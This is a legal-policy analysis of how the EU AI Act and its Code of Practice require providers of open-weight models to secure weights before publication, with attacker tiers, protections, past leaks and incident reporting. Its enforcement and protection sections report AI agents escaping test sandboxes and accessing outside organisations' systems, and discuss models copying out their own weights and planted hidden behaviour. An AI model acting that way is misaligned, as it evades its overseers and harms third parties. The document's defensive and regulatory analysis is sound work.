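# Security duties for openly released and fine-tuned AI models under the EU AI Act

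## The EU rules on securing model weights and the terms they use

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must protect them against theft and leaks. Some of those companies also publish models for anyone to download, and it is not obvious what a duty to guard a model requires of a company that intends to give it away.

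### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

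Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Anyone who holds the weights could also fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests, without needing permission.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Open release means making the weights available for anyone to download, under any licence. The developer then permanently loses that control, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, and those people can pass them on. The developer loses control in the same way if the weights are stolen.

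### The law, the Code and the Guidelines

Under Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models) must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not list measures or describe the attackers that the protection should withstand. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, adds a little detail. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, names securing the weights as one form of protection, and extends the protection, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Article 55(1)(d) does not include the lifecycle wording, which matters for any argument about how long the duty lasts.

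The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code) is far more detailed, but signing it is voluntary. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces its text on an unofficial site. In Commitment 6, signatories promise specific protections against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could therefore keep every promise and still be found in breach of Article 55. Providers can also comply with that article without signing the Code.

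The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (the Guidelines), dated 18 July 2025, set out the Commission's reading of who has which duties under the Act. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that reads the Act differently will probably have to defend that reading before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of these models, and perhaps in court.

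The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training that builds general abilities, and to include anything the same provider later does to the model. On that reading, the weights need protection well before any release. Neither Article 55(1)(d) nor recital 115 specifies a starting point.

### Which providers and models the duty covers

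A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it for the first time to a public repository for direct download. In that case, the provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that hosts the repository.

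A general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) adds a presumption based on the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetical step such as a multiplication, and the presumption applies above 10^25 of them. For ordinary language models, engineers commonly estimate the total as

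training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

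Under the Guidelines, a developer who merges several sets of weights must add up the compute used to produce all of them. A developer who trains a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) need not count the larger model's training, but must count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. A strong distilled model can therefore stay below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic-risk model on other criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

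Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Because developers allocate computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute to within 30% before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold.

The provider can contest the classification in the same notification, and it carries the burden of proof. Two details of the procedure matter for publishers of open weights:

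- Safety measures are no argument. The Commission does not accept that a model falls outside the class because its provider has reduced the risks or plans to; that work belongs to the provider's duties once the model is in the class.
- The standard moves. "Most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP but trails the leading models has a real argument to make.

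Filing the argument does not suspend the extra duties, which include security. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. An acceptance may not be permanent, because the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially.

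The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act under Article 51(3), but it does not appear to have done so in the first months after the Guidelines came out. The Commission's Q&A still gave 10^25 in April 2026. In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. A provider close to the threshold should still check for a later amendment.

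### Why an open licence does not lift the security duty

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some providers of openly licensed models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative in the Union. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

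The open-source waivers do not affect Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models, and they do not apply to those models anyway. A provider that publishes a systemic-risk model under even the most permissive licence therefore keeps both the documentation duties and the security duty. The European Commission states that providers of systemic-risk models must comply with all the obligations, whether or not the models are open-source. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, the Code likewise excludes systemic-risk models from the open-source exemption to its documentation measures.

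The reasoning behind the waivers would not justify extending them to security duties anyway. Recital 102 justifies them partly by saying that a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been transparent. That is a fair reason to ask for less paperwork, but it has no bearing on whether someone could steal the weights before the provider has decided to publish them.

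The waivers also cover fewer models than the everyday sense of "open" suggests. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission's Guidelines rule out licences limited to research and licences that require a further agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence requires such an agreement above 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading even a small model released under it would not qualify. Licences may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

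The security duty in Article 55(1)(d) applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Small open models fall outside that class, so they are exempt regardless of their licence or whether their weights are public.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Signing the Code changes how a provider shows that it complies. The AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025, so under paragraphs 94 to 96 of the Guidelines, the European Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments. The Commission may also count those commitments in a signatory's favour when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. It may face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the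 AI Office knows less about what the provider does. A provider that signs only some chapters gets the benefits of signing only for those chapters.

The Code is a stopgap until harmonised European standards exist. A provider that meets those standards will have a legal presumption of conformity, which it cannot get by following the Code.

Publishers of open weights have split over whether to sign the Code of Practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. Mistral, a French company, has published the weights of many of its models, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published some smaller ones. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI, which has released the weights of older Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains Commitment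 6, which covers weight security. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese publisher such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Article 55 applies to any of these companies that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed.

### Dates, powers and the first enforcement steps

The duties arrived before the means to enforce them:

- 2 August 2025: the duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply, including the security duty.
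- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to investigate and to fine.
- 2 August 2027: providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline to the older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and it counts a provider's later work on the same pre-trained model as part of that lifecycle. An updated version released in 2026 can therefore still fall under the 2027 deadline.

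Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate a model itself, and demand corrective measures. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings to impose fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The corrective measures include recalling a model from the market, but if the model's weights are public, a recall could do little more than stop the provider from supplying further copies.

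The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information almost as soon as it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026 and adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date seems more reliable because his firm represents model providers and he watched the process from their side.

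Reports also differ on the number of companies. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told journalists that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and security, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 in the copyright group alone, which fits the announced total less well.

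Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 made the security questions more pressing. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed to the news agency dpa in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions went beyond theft by outsiders and covered whether providers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. None of these accounts describes the Commission asking how a company protects weights that it plans to publish.

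On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models had caused them, and what the companies had changed since. By then, all the companies had answered the August requests. In the same conversation, which ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also covers, Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

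In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the journalist Luca Bertuzzi had already described the EU as investigating the two companies. That is true only in a loose sense, because a request for information comes before any formal proceeding, and in November Virkkunen said investigations were possible but did not announce one. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as questioning the companies on 24 November.

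The incidents have also exposed a dispute about the reach of the Act. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that its research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. There is some support for this in Article 3(63), which excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a company first places a model on the market by publishing its weights, then on the lawyers' reading the law may never oblige it to keep them secret.

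The Commission answers with its broad view of the model lifecycle. The Act partly supports this view, because Article 52(1) can require notification before training has finished, which suggests that the Act covers unreleased models. But the duty to notify is separate from the duty to secure the model, and the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the security duty begins as early.

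## What must be protected before the weights are published

### When the duty begins

Developers that intend to publish a model's weights usually keep them private for months while they train, adjust and test the model. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers to protect the weights during that period.

The narrow reading relies on the exclusion in Article 3(63) for models still in research and development, and on the Act's definition of placing on the market as the first supply of a model in the EU, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) adds that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before it reaches the market. On this reading, a developer with an unpublished model is not yet a provider, so it cannot breach a provider's duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says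 Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have similar doubts about how far the Commission's powers extend to the testing incidents of summer 2026.

The broad reading relies on duties that would make little sense if the Act applied only from release. One is the early notification under Article 52(1). Under recital 114, providers should also evaluate a systemic-risk model before first placing it on the market. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that companies never release publicly.

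The European Commission also reads the Act broadly, but its Guidelines contain two possible starting points. One is the start of the large pre-training run, not counting smaller experimental runs before it. The other comes from paragraph 27, under which the systemic-risk duties apply once the model meets the conditions for classification. That could happen when cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, which for a model like Llama 3.1 405B would be roughly a quarter of the way through training. The difference is unlikely to matter much to a cautious developer, which will want its protections in place before the run starts.

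The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better, but it has an odd result for open release. A company that sells access over the internet would have to guard its weights from launch, while one that goes straight to a public download might never have to. If a developer's weights leaked a month before release and it then cancelled the release, it would never have been a provider. Recital 115 lists accidental leaks among the dangers to guard against, so the drafters probably did not mean to exclude those leaks. A court that emphasizes the purpose of the duty would probably side with the Commission. A court reviewing a fine might keep more strictly to the wording, because companies are entitled to know in advance what conduct the law punishes.

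The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because many developers supply a model in some other form before they publish it. The Guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model) and copying it onto a customer's own machines. If a developer gives a European business partner the weights three weeks before the public release, the duty may therefore start then, even on the narrow reading.

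Signatories of the Code have less room to argue, since the Code's recitals extend their commitments to development before a model reaches the market. A signatory must also complete a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it manages systemic risks in general, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and no later than two weeks before release. The framework has to outline the security mitigations the signatory would need at each level of risk, and the signatory must give the AI Office access to it within five business days.

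The Model Report, which describes the protections the company actually used, is due only when the model goes on the market. For an openly released model, the AI Office may first read how the company protected the weights on the day they are published.

### The attackers that a provider must plan for

Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a signatory writes a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to withstand. The goal must cover non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the signatory expects. It must also take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

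In the text that Zacherl reproduces, the Code defines non-state external threats as hostile operations by attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. The definition closely follows the third of five attacker categories in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND that the Code names as relevant guidance.

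| RAND category | People and time | Budget for the operation | Treatment in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Weaker than the attackers in the Code's definition |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weaker than the attackers in the Code's definition |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Matches the definition; insiders have a separate one |
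| 4. Routine operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, about a year | Up to $10 million | Only if the company expects them |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Only if the company expects them |

Measure 6.1 of the Code does not mention states. A company with one of the world's leading models would find it hard to claim that it expects no interest from foreign intelligence services, so for that company "other expected threat actors" should include at least RAND's fourth category. The Code does not settle this, and a company with a less advanced model could reasonably stop at the third category. RAND doubted in 2024 that a company could withstand the fifth without government help.

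The definition will also become less adequate over time, because it describes attackers by their number, time and budget, and AI tools increase what a team of ten can do with the same budget. The requirement to consider expected capabilities partly makes up for this, but it covers only the capabilities of the company's own models, not the tools an attacker might use.

Under the Code, insider threats include disgruntled employees, senior managers, spies who have taken a job at the company, AI models that copy their own weights out of storage, and accidental leaks. The Commission appears to share the concern about AI models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the August 2026 requests were above all about how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model.

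Measure 6.2 requires protections that meet the Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. The appendix sets objectives and gives a method for each. A signatory may replace a method, for example because its computing systems are unusual, if the replacement achieves the same objective. The signatory must then justify the substitution in its Model Report. Small companies can shorten their Model Reports, but Commitment 6 holds them to the same security requirements as other signatories.

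Signatories may also phase in the protections as the model's capabilities grow. This is sensible early in training, when the model can do very little. It does not justify leaving security until the end, because a model gains much of its ability well before training finishes.

### How the protections work

Some of the measures in Appendix 4 are ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters, rules on USB sticks and timely software updates. These block the routes intruders tend to try first. The measures specific to model weights need more explanation.

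Training produces many copies of the weights besides the one a company eventually publishes. Developers regularly save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, to resume training after a failure. Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B. Any checkpoint from the last three quarters of a run that size would have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the Code, companies should therefore keep a secure register of every device and location that holds weights, with alerts if someone copies them to a device the company does not manage. The register cannot prevent theft, but it helps the company find forgotten copies and trace leaked files to their source.

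Encryption protects the copies in storage and in transit. The Code asks for at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to keep keys from leaving the machine. Someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer then cannot read the weights. The company should decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so no readable copy stays on a disk.

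The weights must still be readable while the model runs, so encrypted storage does not stop someone who controls the machine at that moment. Confidential computing narrows this gap by having the processor keep the weights in a sealed area of memory that the operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read. The processor also sends the company a signed record of the software it is running, and the company releases the decryption key only if the record matches an approved version. This protects against a dishonest employee of a cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

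Confidential computing is weaker against attackers with physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the sealed areas of current server processors. The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", and separately for restricting physical access to data centres and inspecting them regularly. TEE.fail is a good reason not to treat either measure as a substitute for the other.

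The Code also asks signatories to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights. A company should authorise only the people and software that need access, check those permissions at least every six months, and have its security team or automated tools review the interfaces' code. It should also limit how fast data can leave. An intruder could copy the 800 gigabytes of a 400-billion-parameter model in about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 74 days at 1 megabit per second. A strict limit gives the security team time to notice a theft, and it need not affect ordinary users because text answers contain little data.

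To guard against insiders, the Code lists background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights or to the systems that control access. It also lists periodic integrity tests of staff and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Background checks are most useful against someone who joins in order to steal and less useful against an employee who becomes disloyal later, which is one reason to keep the number of people with direct access small.

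The Code suggests sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in which a model can run code without reaching the rest of the network. Sandboxes and other test restrictions fail often enough that a company should not depend on them alone. Soares reports that, according to Google, a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after guessing credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use. The incident did not involve theft of the model's own weights. Keeping the weights on a different machine from the sandbox adds a second barrier, because even a model with internet access must be able to read its weights before it can copy them.

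The insider measures also include checking the training data for signs of tampering. This matters a great deal for open release, though it does not prevent leaks. If someone plants hidden behaviour in a model before publication, every downloaded copy will contain it, and the developer cannot replace those copies.

Finally, a signatory has to check that its protections work. Appendix 4 lists simulated attacks by a red team, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tools that detect suspicious activity, and a security team that responds to alerts. It calls for independent outside reviews only if the signatory lacks the expertise. A large developer could therefore do most of the assessment in-house, and the AI Office would have to judge the result largely from the company's description.

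### Three leaks

None of the three best-known leaks of open-weight developers' language models seems to have required a sophisticated break-in.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for access under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised the company's safeguards in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, the following month under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

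At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leaked file. Mensch suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal.

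On 22 July 2024, forum users shared a link to roughly 800 gigabytes of files that they described as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released the model the next day, so the leak made little difference to anyone's access. Meta does not appear to have explained publicly how the files got out.

LLaMA and the Mistral model were far less powerful than the models that Article 55 covers. The largest LLaMA model was trained with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, one-eighteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. Of the three, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold, and it leaked a year before the duty began to apply. The three cases are therefore weak evidence about how much harm a leak of a systemic-risk model would do.

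These cases are more useful as evidence of how leaks happen. In the Mistral case, and probably in the LLaMA case, the weights leaked through someone who had permission to have them. Encrypted storage and hardened interfaces do little to stop a recipient who already has a readable copy from sharing it. The sample is biased, however, because the public learns of a leak when somebody posts the files. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, so these cases do not show that sophisticated theft is rare.

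### Whether a plan to publish lowers the protection needed

A company that plans to publish its weights must still protect them from ten professional hackers, because neither the Act nor the Code contains an exception for planned releases. Appendix 4 covers all "unreleased" parameters, including those the company will later publish. Measure 6.2 allows companies to stage their security measures according to a model's capabilities, but not according to release plans. Commitment 6 ends only when the weights are actually published or securely deleted. The Code also exempts models weaker than one that anyone can already download, whether or not the company intends to publish them.

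The company can still reasonably argue that lighter security is enough before release. Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of protection, and Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from leaks and theft acceptable. If the company has already concluded that it can safely give the model to everyone next week, a theft today adds only a week of exposure.

The strength of this argument depends on how certain the release is. Suppose that a company plans to publish in four weeks and expects people to use the model for two years. Call the harm that it accepts over those two years 1 unit. If the release goes ahead as planned, a leak today adds about 0.04 units. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the remaining tests will reveal a danger serious enough to cancel the release, and that the model would then cause 10 units of harm if it got out. The expected extra harm from a leak today is

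0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.04 units

These figures are invented, but they show why an early leak matters. Almost all the expected harm comes from the case where the company would have cancelled the release. If the tests are complete and the chance of cancellation has fallen to 1%, the same calculation gives about 0.14 units. The argument for lighter protection is therefore strongest in the last few days before release, when the protections are already in place and removing them would save little.

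Companies change their plans, so an intention to release a model's weights is weak evidence of what a company will do several months later. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models to run more safety tests, then published them on 5 August. In April 2025, Meta previewed a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, alongside two smaller models. It published the weights of the smaller models but does not appear to have published Behemoth.

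Planning to publish one version of a model does not remove the need to protect the others. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release those versions. Someone who stole them would get the results of a skilled team's work on making the model more dangerous, which the public version does not contain.

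Some companies delay publishing the weights, for instance by first offering the model through an API and watching for misuse. The Code lists initially withholding the weights as an example of a safety mitigation. This mitigation fails if someone steals the weights, so it depends on good security.

Evaluators and launch partners complicate security because they may need access before the public does. Evaluators may need to examine a model's internal computations or test the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and under the Code the signatory must consider the security risks of giving them that access. Outside evaluators must have appropriate information security, and the Code's background-check measure still applies when they are given access. Many of them will not need their own copy of the weights, since they can work through an API or on hardware that the company supplies. According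 to Euractiv, the Commission's August requests also covered the access that developers give to outside evaluators.

Launch partners are harder to cover, because a cloud company needs the weights in advance to offer a model on release day. Meta named more than 25 partners for Llama 3.1. The Code has no specific rules for them. The register must cover all locations, so it should list partners' copies, but it is unclear whether the "contractors" who need background checks include a cloud company's engineers. A developer could send encrypted files early and withhold the key until release day, although any partner that has to test the model would need the key sooner. Given how the Mistral model leaked, the lack of specific rules for launch partners looks more urgent for publishers of open weights than the lack of a clear rule on state attackers.

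### Reporting stolen weights

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The measure expressly includes exfiltration of weights, which the Code defines as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing or transferring the model's weights or associated assets from secure storage. Because access is enough, the signatory does not have to prove that someone took a copy. It must also report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the breach.

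The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It must cover:

- when the incident began and ended, as far as the company knows
- which model was involved, and how
- the harm, the people affected and the chain of events
- what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that the authorities do

A signatory that lacks some of this information must say so in the report. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days. It must keep the records for at least five years. A near miss does not trigger the five-day deadline, but it may require the signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

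The Act is less clear than the Code about whether providers must report stolen weights. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of weights does not obviously fit any of these until someone uses the weights to cause harm. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that the Act does not require it to report a theft, but staying silent would be a considerable risk.

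The Code's definition of exfiltration also doesn't fit leaks like LLaMA's well. A researcher with permission to hold the weights is an authorised actor, and people who download the files from 4chan do not take them from the company's secure storage. The company should probably report such a leak anyway, because the Code gives exfiltration only as one example of a serious breach. The Code makes no exception for leaks just before publication. If a signatory discovered a theft the day before a planned release, it would still have to report it to the AI Office, even though the deadline would fall after the weights had become public.

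OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their testing incidents in the summer of 2026 before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials it quotes did not say whether the companies were following the Code's reporting procedure or volunteering the information.

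## When publication ends the security duty

Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Commitment 6 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, therefore requires signatories to keep up their protections only until the weights have been "made publicly available for download or securely deleted". The Act and the Guidelines contain no similar end point.

A company that stops offering a model but keeps its weights must still protect them under Commitment 6. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The commitment will apply to those weights until Anthropic publishes them or they fall under the Code's exemption for models weaker than an open one. A company that chooses to delete the weights instead must find every copy, including forgotten checkpoints. The Code does not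 define secure deletion, but destroying the only encryption key would probably count, because nobody could read the remaining copies.

### Release by the company and release by a thief

Commitment 6 does not specify who must make the weights available for the commitment to end. If a thief posts them on a file-sharing network where anyone can download them, the company could argue that the leak ended its duty to secure them.

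Several parts of the Code count against this argument. Commitment 6 is meant to keep risks acceptable, including those from unauthorised releases. Measure 3.5 lists making weights publicly available as one way a signatory can choose to give outside evaluators access, which treats publication as the signatory's choice. In the Code's recital on interpretation, signatories also accept that its commitments should be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The limitation of Appendix 4 to "unreleased" parameters is weaker evidence against the argument, because the Code also uses the phrase "unauthorised releases", which makes a leak a kind of release. On balance, the security duty should end with the company's own decision to publish.

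Whether the literal reading is correct matters less than it might seem. Even on that reading, a leak would not excuse the poor security that led to it, and the Commission could still act on that failure. Encrypting the company's own copy also achieves very little once thousands of people have the file.

The difference matters most in the first hours. The thief may still be inside the company's network, where other versions of the model are stored. The leak may also be less complete than it looks, for example if the link stops working after an hour or part of the file is missing. A company that treated the first forum post as the end of its duty would stop while containment could still help.

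If a leak undermines the company's reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable, the company may also have to update its Model Report. Providers that have not signed the Code should expect to report a theft too. In paragraph 103 of the Guidelines, the European Commission states that the AI Office reads the Act's duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights. A provider could still rely on the narrower definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), but that would contradict its supervisor's published position.

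### How public the download must be

The Code does not define "publicly available for download" either, but the European Commission's Guidelines interpret similar words in the Act's open-source waivers. According to the Guidelines, a provider that wants a waiver must publish the weights in a form that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. The provider may verify users' identities, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

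Signatories agree to interpret the Code's safety and security chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, so these paragraphs are relevant. But the waivers are a reward for openness, whereas when the security duty in Commitment 6 ends depends on whether secrecy still protects anyone. A model could be available for download on terms too restrictive for a waiver and still be public enough for the security duty to end.

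Identity checks are the most common restriction. To download Llama models from Hugging Face, users give Meta their name, date of birth and employer or university, and accept the licence. If almost everyone who fills in such a form gets the weights, the weights are effectively public. For the original LLaMA release in 2023, by contrast, Meta decided case by case which researchers got access. A workable test is whether an ordinary member of the public who gives truthful details can get the weights without the company exercising real discretion.

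A free and open-source licence must allow redistribution, so the first person to pass the check can lawfully upload the weights to a site that has no check. The check then delays public access by only a few hours or days. For the check to limit who holds the model, the company needs to forbid redistribution and keep protecting its own copies, and the LLaMA leak suggests that even this may not work for long.

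Some licences exclude users in the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives people domiciled in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Whether this exclusion keeps the models off the EU market is a separate question from whether their weights are public.

A developer may supply a model outside the EU to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The European Commission still considers the developer the provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside such products. Meta's licence probably doesn't meet this condition, because it allows people in the EU to use products that contain the models. If a developer does exclude the EU completely, the company that sells the product becomes the provider and would have a duty to secure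 weights that it cannot keep secret.

Geography matters much less to whether the weights are public, because someone in Toronto can download the file and send it to Lyon. The recipient may have no right to use the model, but the secrecy that Commitment 6 protects is gone, so the commitment should end for those weights.

### Unpublished versions of a published model

Companies rarely publish every version of a model, and the European Commission counts all the versions a company develops from one pre-training run as a single model. If publishing any version ended the security duty for the whole model, a company could publish a weak version and stop guarding a much stronger one.

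The Code's glossary mostly rules this out. It defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, depending on context. For assessing and mitigating risk, the term generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safety mitigations. For comparisons between models, it means a single version, and the glossary gives Commitment 6 as an example. That example fits the exemption for weaker models, which compares one model with another, but not the rule on when the security duty ends, which involves no comparison.

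If the general rule were applied strictly, the duty would last until the company had published or deleted every version that contributes to the risk. Until then, the company would have to guard copies of weights that are already public, which would be pointless. It makes more sense for the duty to end separately for each set of weights when the company publishes it. Appendix 4 supports this reading because it protects unreleased parameters, not unreleased models, and a withheld version's parameters stay unreleased whatever else the company publishes. Under both readings, the withheld versions still need protection.

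How much that protection achieves varies a lot between versions.

**Compressed copies.** Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Storing Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce it from 810 gigabytes to about 203. A well-quantised model usually performs almost as well as the original, so if a developer has published only the quantised copy, someone who stole the original would gain little. The security duty still applies to the original, which is probably slightly more capable than the published copy.

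**Distilled models.** A distilled model is usually less capable than the larger model it imitates. Meta published Llama 4 Maverick, which it had trained partly by distillation from the larger, unpublished Behemoth, so a thief who took Behemoth would have gained something the public did not have.

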